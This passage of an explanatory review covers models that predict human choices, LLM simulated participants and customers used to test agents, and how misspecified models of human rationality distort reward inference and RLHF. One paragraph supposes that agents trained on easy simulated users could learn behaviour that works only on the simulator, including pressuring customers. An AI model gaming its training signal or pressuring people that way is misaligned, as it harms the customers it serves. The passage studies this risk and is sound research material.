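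Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions. The false instruction is weak evidence for this, because the transcript then showed a participant who did not press J every time, and a model meant to predict that participant's choices should ignore the instruction. The test with only the choices is stronger evidence, but people repeat themselves and alternate in regular ways, so a model can legitimately use their past choices to predict the next one. Centaur also did better with the complete transcripts than with any of the altered ones, so it was using more than the shortcuts.

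A broader test came from Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and removed information step by step in 27 experiments, using eight of the models. They measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing survived:

share kept = (guessing score − score with information removed) ÷ (guessing score − score with full transcript)

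All three scores are negative log-likelihoods. A result of 1 means the model lost nothing, 0 means it did no better than guessing, and a negative result means it did worse than guessing.

| What the model could read | Share kept |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| The same sentences with details of the options and results blanked out | −0.12 |
| Past choices, with minimal instructions | −0.26 |

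Removing the instructions did little harm, as Liu and Ding had found. But the models became useless without the text describing what the participants had seen and what had happened after each choice. Past choices alone were therefore enough in only a few experiments.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly changed the models' predictions in a task where people judged unrelated sets of objects, but it did change them in a task where each offer of money depended on the previous answer, which made the order informative. Both results suggest that the models had learned something about how the tasks work.

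The reply may not hold for Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters and might use information differently from the eight models tested, all of which had 14 billion or fewer. Transcripts with blanked-out details also look unlike anything in the training data, so scores may have dropped partly because the format was unfamiliar. The negative scores support this explanation, since a model that merely lacked information could have avoided them by guessing.

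### Predictions outside the training experiments

The experiments with smaller models also show that, after this kind of training, success on familiar tasks is a poor guide to success on new ones. On new participants in familiar experiments, models with 0.6 billion parameters could match Oh and Gobet's own copy of Centaur if training could change enough of their parameters. All 14 trained models beat the best untrained model in the study, a Qwen3 base model with 14 billion parameters. On 18 new experiments, only three of them beat it, although this is a demanding comparison because most of the 14 were smaller than that base model. Larger models were clearly better at the new tasks.

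Training on a task may not always be necessary for a model to fit people's choices. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, examined a learning task that Centaur's developers had used as important evidence. They gave other language models background information about the task but did not train them on it, and some of these models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Da Pelo and colleagues therefore warn against inferring that a model thinks like a person because it makes similar choices.

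Training on human decisions might also change how reasoning affects a model's predictions. Oh and Gobet describe a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model on people's risky choices with reinforcement learning (training by reward). The model learned to write out reasoning that made its predictions more accurate. So reasoning need not make a model overestimate people's rationality if training rewards the model for predicting what people will do.

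Oh and Gobet recommend using models like Centaur to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment, so that psychologists can see how much a theory still has to explain. They trust these estimates only for the kinds of experiment in the training data. Centaur's training dataset, Psych-101, draws its participants largely from rich Western countries and consists mostly of laboratory tasks on learning and decision-making. These tasks are very different from deciding whether to have an operation or which mortgage to choose.

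## Simulated participants and simulated users compared with real people

Researchers use language models as simulated participants in experiments and surveys, and developers use them as simulated users who talk to an AI system during testing or training. Simulated participants often react to a change in the same direction as people do, but their answers vary much less. Simulated users tend to be more polite, more forthcoming and easier to satisfy than real customers, so AI systems usually perform better with them than with people. Most of these errors have little to do with models overestimating how rational people are.

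### Management experiments

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) tested 11 language models on nine experiments about how managers and customers handle stock, supply contracts, auctions and queues. The human data came from a 2023 project in which several teams repeated each experiment. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and none used a built-in reasoning mode. The prompts usually cast the model as a manager and told it to maximise profit, so its answers were choices made in that role, not predictions about people.

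An effect counted as reproduced if it went in the same direction as in people and was statistically significant. By this standard, Qwen2.5-72B reproduced seven of the nine experiments and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B reproduced three. The models did worst when several simulated people had to interpret one another's behaviour. In one experiment, customers decided whether to buy a product after seeing how long they would have to wait for it. If some customers know the product's quality, a long wait suggests that the product is good and a short wait suggests that it is bad. DeepSeek-V3 treated a long wait as a good sign and GPT-4 treated a short wait as a bad sign, but no model did both.

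In the experiments with a single decision-maker, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao found that models were closer to the optimal decision than people were on average. Their forecasting results only partly support this. Participants predicted the next day's demand from past demand, and the researchers estimated how strongly they reacted to the latest surprise:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (actual demand − old forecast)

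When demand fluctuates around a fixed level, the best α is 0 because the surprises carry no information. When the level itself keeps shifting, the best α in this experiment is 0.94.

| Forecaster | α, stable demand | α, unstable demand | Average distance from the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 0 | 0.94 | 0 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
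| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

Suppose the forecast was 100 and demand was 120. In the stable case, the best new forecast is still 100, but people would raise theirs to about 112 and GPT-4 to about 103. In the unstable case, the best new forecast is 119, and people would raise theirs to 118 but GPT-4 only to 107. The models reacted less than people in both cases, so their forecasts were closer to the best one when demand was stable and further from it when demand was unstable. Averaged over the two cases, only Llama-3.3-70B came closer to the best forecast than people did.

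All 11 models still reproduced the human effect of overreacting to stable demand and underreacting to unstable demand. A forecaster who used an α of 0.2 in every situation would show the same effect without noticing whether demand was stable.

### Correct effects and wrong distributions

An average effect can be exactly right even when the simulated answers look nothing like people's. Suppose ten shop managers order stock for an ordinary week and for a sale:

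| | Ordinary week | Sale week | Average increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real managers | Five order 30, five order 70 | Five order 40, five order 80 | 10 |
| Simulated managers | All ten order 50 | All ten order 60 | 10 |

The average orders of the simulated and real managers match in both weeks, and so does the effect of the sale. But a supplier who can deliver at most 65 units to each shop would conclude from the simulation that they could fill every order, even though half of the real managers will ask for 80.

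Zhang, Zhang and Zhao measured such differences with the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the simulated answers would have to move, on average, to match the human ones. In the sale-week example, this distance is 20 units even though the averages are identical. In the actual experiments, the distances were large for all 11 models. For Llama-3.3-70B, which they examined as a representative strong model, the difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of the distance in four of the nine experiments. In two others, most of the distance came from the difference in averages.

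A narrow spread also makes it easier to pass a significance test, because the same difference between two averages stands out more when the answers vary less. A simulation can therefore produce a clearer result than the human experiment because it understates how much people differ.

Asking Llama-3.3-70B to explain its reasoning first often moved its average closer to people's but did little to bring the spread closer to theirs. The written reasoning suggests this was partly because the model, when uncertain, often settled on one quantity and justified repeating it, whereas people kept adjusting after each outcome. Horowitz and Plonsky likewise found that models and people with similar averages behaved differently from round to round.

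Making the model's word choices more random helped more. With the best settings, the distance for Qwen2.5-32B fell by 12% to 76%, depending on the experiment. But the best settings differed between experiments, and the researchers found them by comparing the output with human answers, which someone running a new study would not have yet. Added randomness can also widen the spread without reproducing the reasons one manager orders more than another.

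Giving each simulated participant a different personal profile may not be a better way to create variety, because in the Psych-201 study such details barely improved predictions of individuals.

### Reasons for buying sunscreen

Even a correct distribution of answers could come from the wrong motives. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026) tested whether models could work out why people would or wouldn't buy a product. Ninety-four Indian women rated three sunscreen concepts from 1 ("definitely would not buy") to 5 ("definitely would buy") and explained each rating. One concept was Ayurvedic, one came from a dermatologist, and one was an expensive Korean product.

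Language models sorted the explanations into seven kinds of reason, such as price, trust in the evidence and suitability for daily use. Each reason scored +1 if it favoured buying, −1 if it went against it, and 0 if the person didn't mention it. A statistical model using only the participant's background and the product's features predicted the ratings with an average error of 0.86 points. Adding the participant's reasons cut the error to 0.63.

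Pandey and Jajoo then had a model generate the reasons from the participant's background and the product description, and compared the results on 30 difficult cases:

| Reasons given to the statistical model | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| The person's own | 1.28 |
| None | 1.76 |
| Other people's, shuffled at random | 1.85 |
| Generated by a language model | 2.28 |

The generated reasons were worse than none. The participant had given only about a fifth of the reasons the model listed. The model often repeated selling points from the product description. For example, one woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, while the model might list the natural ingredients as a point in the product's favour.

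The comparison with people's own reasons is somewhat unfair to the model. Participants explained their ratings after choosing them, so they may have been justifying their choices, and their explanations could reveal the ratings in a way that background information couldn't. The comparison with no reasons doesn't have this problem, but it uses only 30 cases, which the researchers chose for their difficulty. A company that relied on the generated reasons might keep advertising a feature that puts customers off.

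### Simulated customers in tests of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using software, such as an airline's booking system. In a widely used test called tau-bench, an agent handles customer-service requests while a second language model plays the customer. The simulated customer follows written instructions, for example to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. At the end, a program checks whether the database has changed as it should.

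*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of the customer, across all 165 tasks. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

The simulators made the tasks easier partly by providing details such as names and order numbers at once, so the agent seldom had to work with incomplete information. They also complained less when something went wrong. GPT-4o's messages differed from people's in several ways:

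| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into a score from 0 to 100 for how closely simulated customers match real people. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Stronger models weren't reliably better at imitating customers. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a prompt describing how simulated customers differ from real ones, some of its behaviour became more like people's, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in a trial on 50 tasks.

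The simulators also rated the conversation more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did by about 55% of the scale, and its overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, so its inflated ratings were about the quality of the experience.

People judged 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check had marked as failures to be successful. The success rates above therefore describe how often the database ended up in the expected state, not how often customers were satisfied.

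More recent simulators may make the test even easier. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh et al., 2026) reports that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82.4–84.4% of the time when three frontier models played the customers, compared with 63.6% with people. But this human figure is identical to the one for GPT-5.2 in the earlier study. If it comes from that study, some of the larger gap is due to GPT-5.5 being a better agent. With simulators trained to behave like users, the success rate was within about 10 points of the human figure.

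### Different simulators and different speakers

An agent's test score can depend on which model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on tau-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

They then asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of these tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. A task's level depended on how many times, from zero to five, the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. The researchers measured how well the simulator represented each group with a calibration error, the average gap between the agent's success rates with people and with the simulator at the same level of difficulty.

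| Participants aged 18–34 | Calibration error (percentage points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Across all ages, the calibration error was 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent's success rate was 50.6% with the first group and 39.4% with the second. Among people aged 55 and over, this difference widened to 19 percentage points. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

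These results also show how similar averages can hide differences between simulated and real users. Because of how the researchers chose the tasks, the agent's average success rate with the simulator was 50%, almost the same as with speakers of Standard American English. But within each level of difficulty, the two rates differed by an average of 11.7 points. With US participants as a whole, the agent succeeded in 31% of the tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and in only 39% of those where it had succeeded three times out of five.

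Chance probably explains part of the gap at the extremes. An agent that fails five times in a row may have been unlucky, and would do better on average if it tried the same tasks again, even with the same simulator. Chance would not explain why the simulator fits one dialect much worse than another.

### Customers who decide not to buy

Participants in both tau-bench studies were following instructions, so they could not lose interest in the purchase as real customers do. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom eventually paid. Chen gave a simulator the start of a conversation and asked it for the customer's next message. Another model then classified both the simulated message and the real one.

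Among customers who did not buy, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. These customers seemed to be considering a purchase in 40.1% of simulated messages, compared with 21.9% of real ones. For instance, where a real customer wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked about the price. The error was especially large after a sales pitch, when 75% of simulated customers and 45% of real ones seemed to be considering the offer.

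Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested nearly eliminated the average error. But simulated non-buyers still seemed slightly too keen, and simulated buyers now seemed too reluctant. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to show disinterest, but not to assign it to the right people.

This conclusion relies on a test that even a perfect simulator would fail, because a simulator cannot know which customers will eventually buy. Suppose that at some point in a conversation half of customers say they are busy and half ask about the price, and that most buyers come from the second group. A perfect simulator would also give each reply half the time, so it would seem too keen when compared with non-buyers and too reluctant when compared with buyers. The better evidence is that, without the extra instruction, the simulator overstated the interest of both buyers and non-buyers. The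 study covers only one service, so the size of the error may differ elsewhere.

### Which errors concern rationality

Most of the differences between real and simulated customers don't show whether people are rational. Someone can be curt and still choose well, and a speaker of African American Vernacular English may reason well and still get worse service because the agent misunderstands her. Losing patience with a slow agent or declining a matchmaking service can also be sensible.

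How people give information is harder to classify as rational or irrational. Supplying every detail at once may save a customer time, but writing a short message and waiting for questions takes less effort. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, found a similar difference in over 2,000 conversations with 146 people about travel, recipes, gifts and learning new skills. Simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts, while people tended to work step by step, which makes sense for someone who is still finding out what she wants.

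Mistakes in following the instructions are closer to bounded rationality, since we would expect people with limited attention to misunderstand instructions or follow only part of them. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. The customer alone was responsible for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. A simulator that rarely makes these mistakes makes people seem more careful than they are, even if it doesn't model how they weigh risks.

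Developers trying to improve a simulator have to work separately on its style, such as rudeness or dialect, and on its mistakes, such as misreading an order number, because changing one does not change the other. Style can still affect the outcome of a test as well as its tone. Seshadri and colleagues found that asking simulators to be less polite reduced the mismatch for some of the worst-represented groups.

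### Training and testing on users who are too easy

An agent tested only on cooperative, consistent simulated customers may fail with real ones. It may never have had to ask for a missing detail, notice that a customer has misunderstood, or check an unclear request before cancelling a booking. Training an agent on simulated customers is riskier than testing it on them, because training can reward behaviour that works only on the simulator. Chen's results suggest that a sales agent trained this way would learn to pressure customers, although Chen did not train one.

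Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether the benefits of such training carry over to people. They trained copies of a small assistant with reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was an ordinary model told to play a user, and another had learned from real users' messages. In the study, 283 participants talked to two assistants side by side about a writing task and chose the better response at each turn.

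Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator. With people, however, the trained assistant beat the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, which is not measurably different from chance. The assistant trained on the more realistic simulator won 58.1% of the time. These results may not apply to larger assistants or to tasks such as customer service.

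Current checks for screening out bad user simulators miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten deliberate faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal, ignoring a requirement or stopping too early. Three existing sets of measures each detected only five or six, and their combined scores even favoured simulated users who had been told to accept broken work. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but they had designed these measures after seeing what the others missed.

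Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons between agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the agents' ranking changes when people replace the simulators, developers shouldn't rely on the simulated result.

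## What theory says about learning preferences from a wrong model of choice

An AI system that infers what people want from their choices needs a model of how they choose, and a wrong model can make it confidently mistaken. More observation doesn't always help, because any behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and errors. But a system that allows for roughly the right bias usually does much better, and a biased person's choices can even reveal more about their preferences than a rational person's. Most of the evidence is mathematical or comes from simulated people, and researchers have demonstrated only some of the steps needed to apply it to deployed assistants.

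### Learning a reward function from choices

A reward function gives each outcome or action a number, with higher numbers for better ones. Reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much reward as it can. Because a good reward function is hard to write by hand, researchers often have the system learn one from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system searches for the reward function that best explains a person's actions, much as observers in the candy experiment inferred what someone liked from what they chose.

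Developers of assistants use a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score answers from these comparisons, and the assistant then learns to give answers with high scores. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the usual model of the rater:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r_A − r_B)))

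Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. The formula is the logit choice rule for two options. If 75% of raters prefer A and β is 1, fitting the reward model gives A a reward that is higher than B's by ln 3, or about 1.1, and treats the other 25% of judgements as noise.

The conclusion is wrong if the majority shares a bias. In a well-known problem, people read about Linda, who cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A reward model trained on their judgements would learn to score the wrong answer higher.

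*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes giving each rater a separate β, which allows for some raters being less careful than others. But this doesn't correct an error that careful and careless raters make equally often. If most raters in both groups choose the wrong answer, the method still rates that answer as better.

### A $20 insurance policy

Suppose someone pays $20 to insure a washing machine against a 5% chance of a $200 repair. A system that assumes people choose by expected value would infer that a breakdown costs her at least $400, since 5% of $400 is $20. It might attribute the extra $200 to the trouble of living without a washing machine.

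A second system uses the decision weights from prospect theory, which treat a 5% chance of a loss as if it were about 11%. Since 11% of $200 is about $22, the purchase makes sense even if a breakdown costs her only the $200 repair.

The difference matters when a fault gives the machine a 50% chance of the same breakdown and a mechanic offers to prevent it for $150.

| | System assuming expected value | System allowing for decision weights |
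|---|---|---|
| Inferred cost of a breakdown | At least $400 | Consistent with $200 |
| Average loss the mechanic would prevent | At least $200 | $100 |
| Recommendation | Pay the $150 | Keep the money |

If a breakdown really costs $200, the first system's advice loses her $50 on average. She probably wouldn't have made this mistake herself, because people tend to underweight a 50% chance of a loss. The system treated a bias about small probabilities as a strong dislike of breakdowns, then applied that supposed dislike to a decision where the bias isn't present.

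The example leaves out the curve in prospect theory's value function. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, the purchase would imply a cost of at least $242, which is still far below $400.

The systems would also disagree about renewing the policy. The first would recommend renewing it at $20. The second could point out that the policy costs twice what it pays back on average, but it should advise her to cancel only if the extra weight she gives to a 5% risk is a mistake. Peace of mind may instead be worth $10 to her, and her purchase fits both explanations.

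### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is completely general. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is whatever process turns the person's wants into actions, including all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The insurance purchase, for instance, has these explanations:

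- She has no preferences at all and buys insurance automatically.
- She values buying insurance for its own sake and does what she values.
- She hates buying insurance and always does what she hates.

All three predict the purchase perfectly. Observing her further can't rule any of them out, because the proof already assumes that the system knows what she would do in every situation. Whatever policy the system follows on her behalf, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some reward function.

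Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The three strange explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour, so they are among the simplest. For every sensible explanation, there is also another of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible. For example, the explanation that someone wants to save money is about as simple as the explanation that they want to lose it and keep failing.

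The results on simplicity assume a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The claim that sensible explanations are more complex than the strange ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how much detail a full account of human bias would need and how often people disagree about what is rational. The mirror-image result doesn't depend on this conjecture.

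People nevertheless judge one another's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about which preferences are plausible and what counts as an error, and that they did not learn these from behaviour alone. A language model might learn them from text in which people explain and criticise each other's choices. These assumptions would help the model rule out absurd explanations of behaviour, but it could also learn the common belief that people are more rational than they are.

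### Learning the biases from data

If the right assumptions about human biases are hard to write down, perhaps a system can learn them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. A system that assumes she overvalues short-term rewards might infer that she enjoys writing through the night.

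Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner with a neural network. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the system knows the person's true rewards in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

They tested the idea on 12 kinds of simulated walker, which moved around a grid where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some walkers were short-sighted, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and half chose with random noise. The score is the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner would earn if it planned using the inferred reward function.

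| How the system modelled the walker | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 80% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned the planner, starting from a rational one | 86% |
| Learned the planner from scratch | 3% |

The last row is what we would expect from the impossibility result when a system makes no assumption about how well people pursue their goals.

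All these systems planned approximately, using a neural network. With an exact planner, the score for a perfectly rational walker rose from about 87% to 98%, and Shah and colleagues conclude that approximate planning lowered scores more than learning the bias raised them. That conclusion is too pessimistic for noisy walkers. The exact planner assumed perfect rationality and scored as low as 9% on some noisy walkers, which pulled its average across all 12 walkers down to 72%.

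Later work has largely removed the loss in performance from approximation on this test. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. The network came close to the maximum score for every kind of walker. In a simulated robotics task, it also saw gestures that only reached towards the goal, and learned from them that an object had to be picked up and placed somewhere.

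The method needs many examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards, and people must continue to behave as they did in those examples after the model is trained. A simulator can supply the true rewards, but nobody has a list of what real people truly want. Researchers could pay participants to pursue a stated goal, which would reveal their biases in that task. But the researchers would then have to assume that participants have the same biases when buying insurance for themselves.

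### When inference is worse than none

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much a wrong model of human choice harms reward inference. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion, and had a system infer their rewards. When the system assumed that systematically biased people only made random errors, its conclusions could be worse than its starting guess.

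The insurance example shows how this can happen. Suppose a breakdown costs the owner $200, but a system assigns equal probability to $200 and $400. The owner treats a 5% risk as if it were 11% and chooses with some noise (a β of 0.1 per dollar), so she buys the $20 policy about 56% of the time. She buys it in six of ten years.

| System's model of her choices | Probability that the cost is $200 |
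|---|---|
| No inference | 50% |
| Noisy, using expected value | 10% |
| Noisy, using decision weights | 98% |

After 20 years and 12 purchases, the system that uses expected value would give a probability of only about 1% to the true cost of a breakdown, $200. More data makes it more confident that the cost is $400, because its model predicts that she would buy the policy 50% of the time at $400 and only 27% of the time at $200, and 50% is much closer to her actual rate of 56%.

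Chan and colleagues also found that an imperfect model of the bias can still help. In many cases, a system that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. This suggests that an assistant could benefit from knowing that people tend to overweight small risks, even if it doesn't know by how much.

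### When irrational choices reveal more

More surprisingly, Chan and colleagues found that an irrational person's preferences can be easier to infer than a rational person's, provided the irrationality is modelled correctly. In a driving simulation, they gave a driver one of four sets of preferences, which differed in how much she cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead always merged into the gap between two cars, whatever her preferences, so her driving revealed almost nothing about them. One who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake when speed mattered enough to her. After watching the short-sighted driver, the system typically gave her true preferences a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for the far-sighted driver, which was no better than guessing.

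The same thing can happen with insurance. Suppose a $20 policy covers a breakdown that has a 5% chance of happening. Someone who follows expected value refuses the policy whether the breakdown would cost her $100 or $300. Someone who weights 5% as 11% refuses it at $100 and buys it at $300, so an observer can tell from her choice which of the two costs she faces. The advantage reverses if the possible costs are $300 and $500, because the second person buys the policy at both and only the first person's choice changes.

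All but one of the biases that Chan and colleagues tested in small random environments were, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality. The exception was "prospect bias", which changes how people value gains and losses but doesn't distort probabilities. A separate bias that made likely and unlikely outcomes seem almost equally probable was among the most informative. The prospect bias result therefore doesn't imply that the distorted probabilities in prospect theory make people harder to understand.

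These findings depend on the system having an accurate model of the bias, and all the people were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that checking the answers with real people would require knowing their true rewards, which researchers could only infer by making the assumptions being tested.

### When small errors stay small

No model of human choice will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a discouraging result and an encouraging one.

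The discouraging result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to turn a steering wheel. For any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose choice probabilities are almost identical to the model's, but whose rewards the system gets wrong by more than half the largest possible error, measured as a squared distance. The proof constructs this person by changing her behaviour at exactly the actions the system happened to observe. Real biases are unlikely to fall on exactly those actions.

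The encouraging result rules out such cases with two assumptions. One is that the data point to a single best-fitting reward function. The other, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that making an option better never makes a person switch away from it. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, better chocolate should not make her choose vanilla. Then:

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2 / c) × divergence between the model and the person

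The divergence measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's, averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant c is larger when the probabilities respond more sharply to changes in the rewards. The bound is on the squared error, so halving the bound on the error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated biases and with ten people who played a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching the pad, so a system that assumed skilled play was wrong about where they were trying to land. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then gradually moved the system's assumptions towards that program. As the assumptions became more accurate, the error in the inferred target fell, with no sudden failures. The game results are useful evidence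 from real behaviour, but they cover only one game and the average habits of ten players.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) seems to contradict this because it uses a different standard. It proves that, under any of the standard models, a wrong assumption about how much a person discounts the future or how she thinks the world works can lead to an inferred reward function that isn't equivalent to the true one. Hong and colleagues derive bounds for both kinds of error, but they accept a small error in the inferred rewards and assume away the problem of several reward functions fitting the same behaviour. They also warn that in some new environments a small error in the rewards could lead to very bad decisions.

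The 2022 paper also finds that assuming noisy rationality is much safer than assuming perfect rationality. But Schwarzer and colleagues explain that noisy rationality reliably identifies the best actions only if people take the best action more often than any other. The insurance buyer fails this condition if we count her overweighting as an error, because she buys the policy more often than not. The majority also chose the worse option, judged by expected value, in about a quarter of the choices13k gambles.

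In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that models of human behaviour will always contain some errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains. They also point out that accuracy matters more for some purposes than others. A system that only has to imitate a person can use an incorrect reward function if it produces the right behaviour, but a system meant to serve her intentions can't.

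### People who are still learning

The methods so far assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same, but people learn from their mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers.

Suppose we know only that a viewer's average shortfall from the best choice eventually disappears. A system can then learn what is best for her by recommending whatever she chose last, and its total loss will be at most slightly larger than hers. But no method can guarantee learning her full reward function. Once she watches only thrillers, we can't tell from her choices whether she finds comedies nearly as good or unbearable.

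Noise helps here because, if she follows the logit rule and her estimates approach her true tastes, a system that knows β can recover how much she likes each option from how often she chooses it. Someone who watches comedies a third of the time evidently likes them more than someone who almost never does.

Neither guarantee applies to a person who never corrects a bias. An insurance buyer who has no breakdown for ten years gets little feedback on whether her policy was worth the money, so copying her latest choice could mean recommending the same expensive policy every year.

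### Training language models on biased judgements

Horter and colleagues ran a direct test with language models. For questions from two collections of cognitive-bias tests, they paired a correct answer with one typical of a bias. They then simulated raters who usually preferred the biased answer, trained a reward model on the ratings, and used the reward model to train a small Mistral model.

One version used the same β for every comparison. In the other, a second language model estimated how likely it was that the preferred answer reflected a bias. A high estimate lowered β for that comparison, which reduced the comparison's influence on the reward model. If three biased ratings each have a β of 0.1 and one correct rating has a β of 0.9, the correct rating outweighs the other three combined.

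The table shows how often the trained model answered correctly on the larger collection. Before training, the model was correct 42.4% of the time.

| Biased ratings for each correct one | Fixed β | Adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a fixed β, raters who were wrong 75% of the time produced an assistant that was wrong 98% of the time. This happens because, under the logit rule, the reward model learns that the biased answer is somewhat better, and reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant to give the higher-scoring answer every time. Other fixed values of β did no better, as we would expect if they mainly change the scale of the rewards.

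The correction worked only where the judging model could recognise the bias. For the 21 types of bias that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types that it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the share rose by at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the model's estimates where they were consistently in the wrong direction.

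The judge supplies the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann thought necessary. The assumption is relatively uncontroversial in the Linda problem, where the correct answer follows from logic. It is much less clear whether someone who pays $10 extra for insurance has made a mistake, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a model overrules what people say they prefer.

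### From the theorems to deployed assistants

The mathematical results hold wherever their assumptions do, and Horter and colleagues have shown that biased ratings can make a small language model biased. However, their ratings were simulated and designed so that the biased answer won at least half the time. Neither the mathematical results nor this experiment measures how often real raters make such errors.

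Real ratings depart from the usual model. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found systematic inconsistency in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the remaining ratings were closer to anyone's true preferences.

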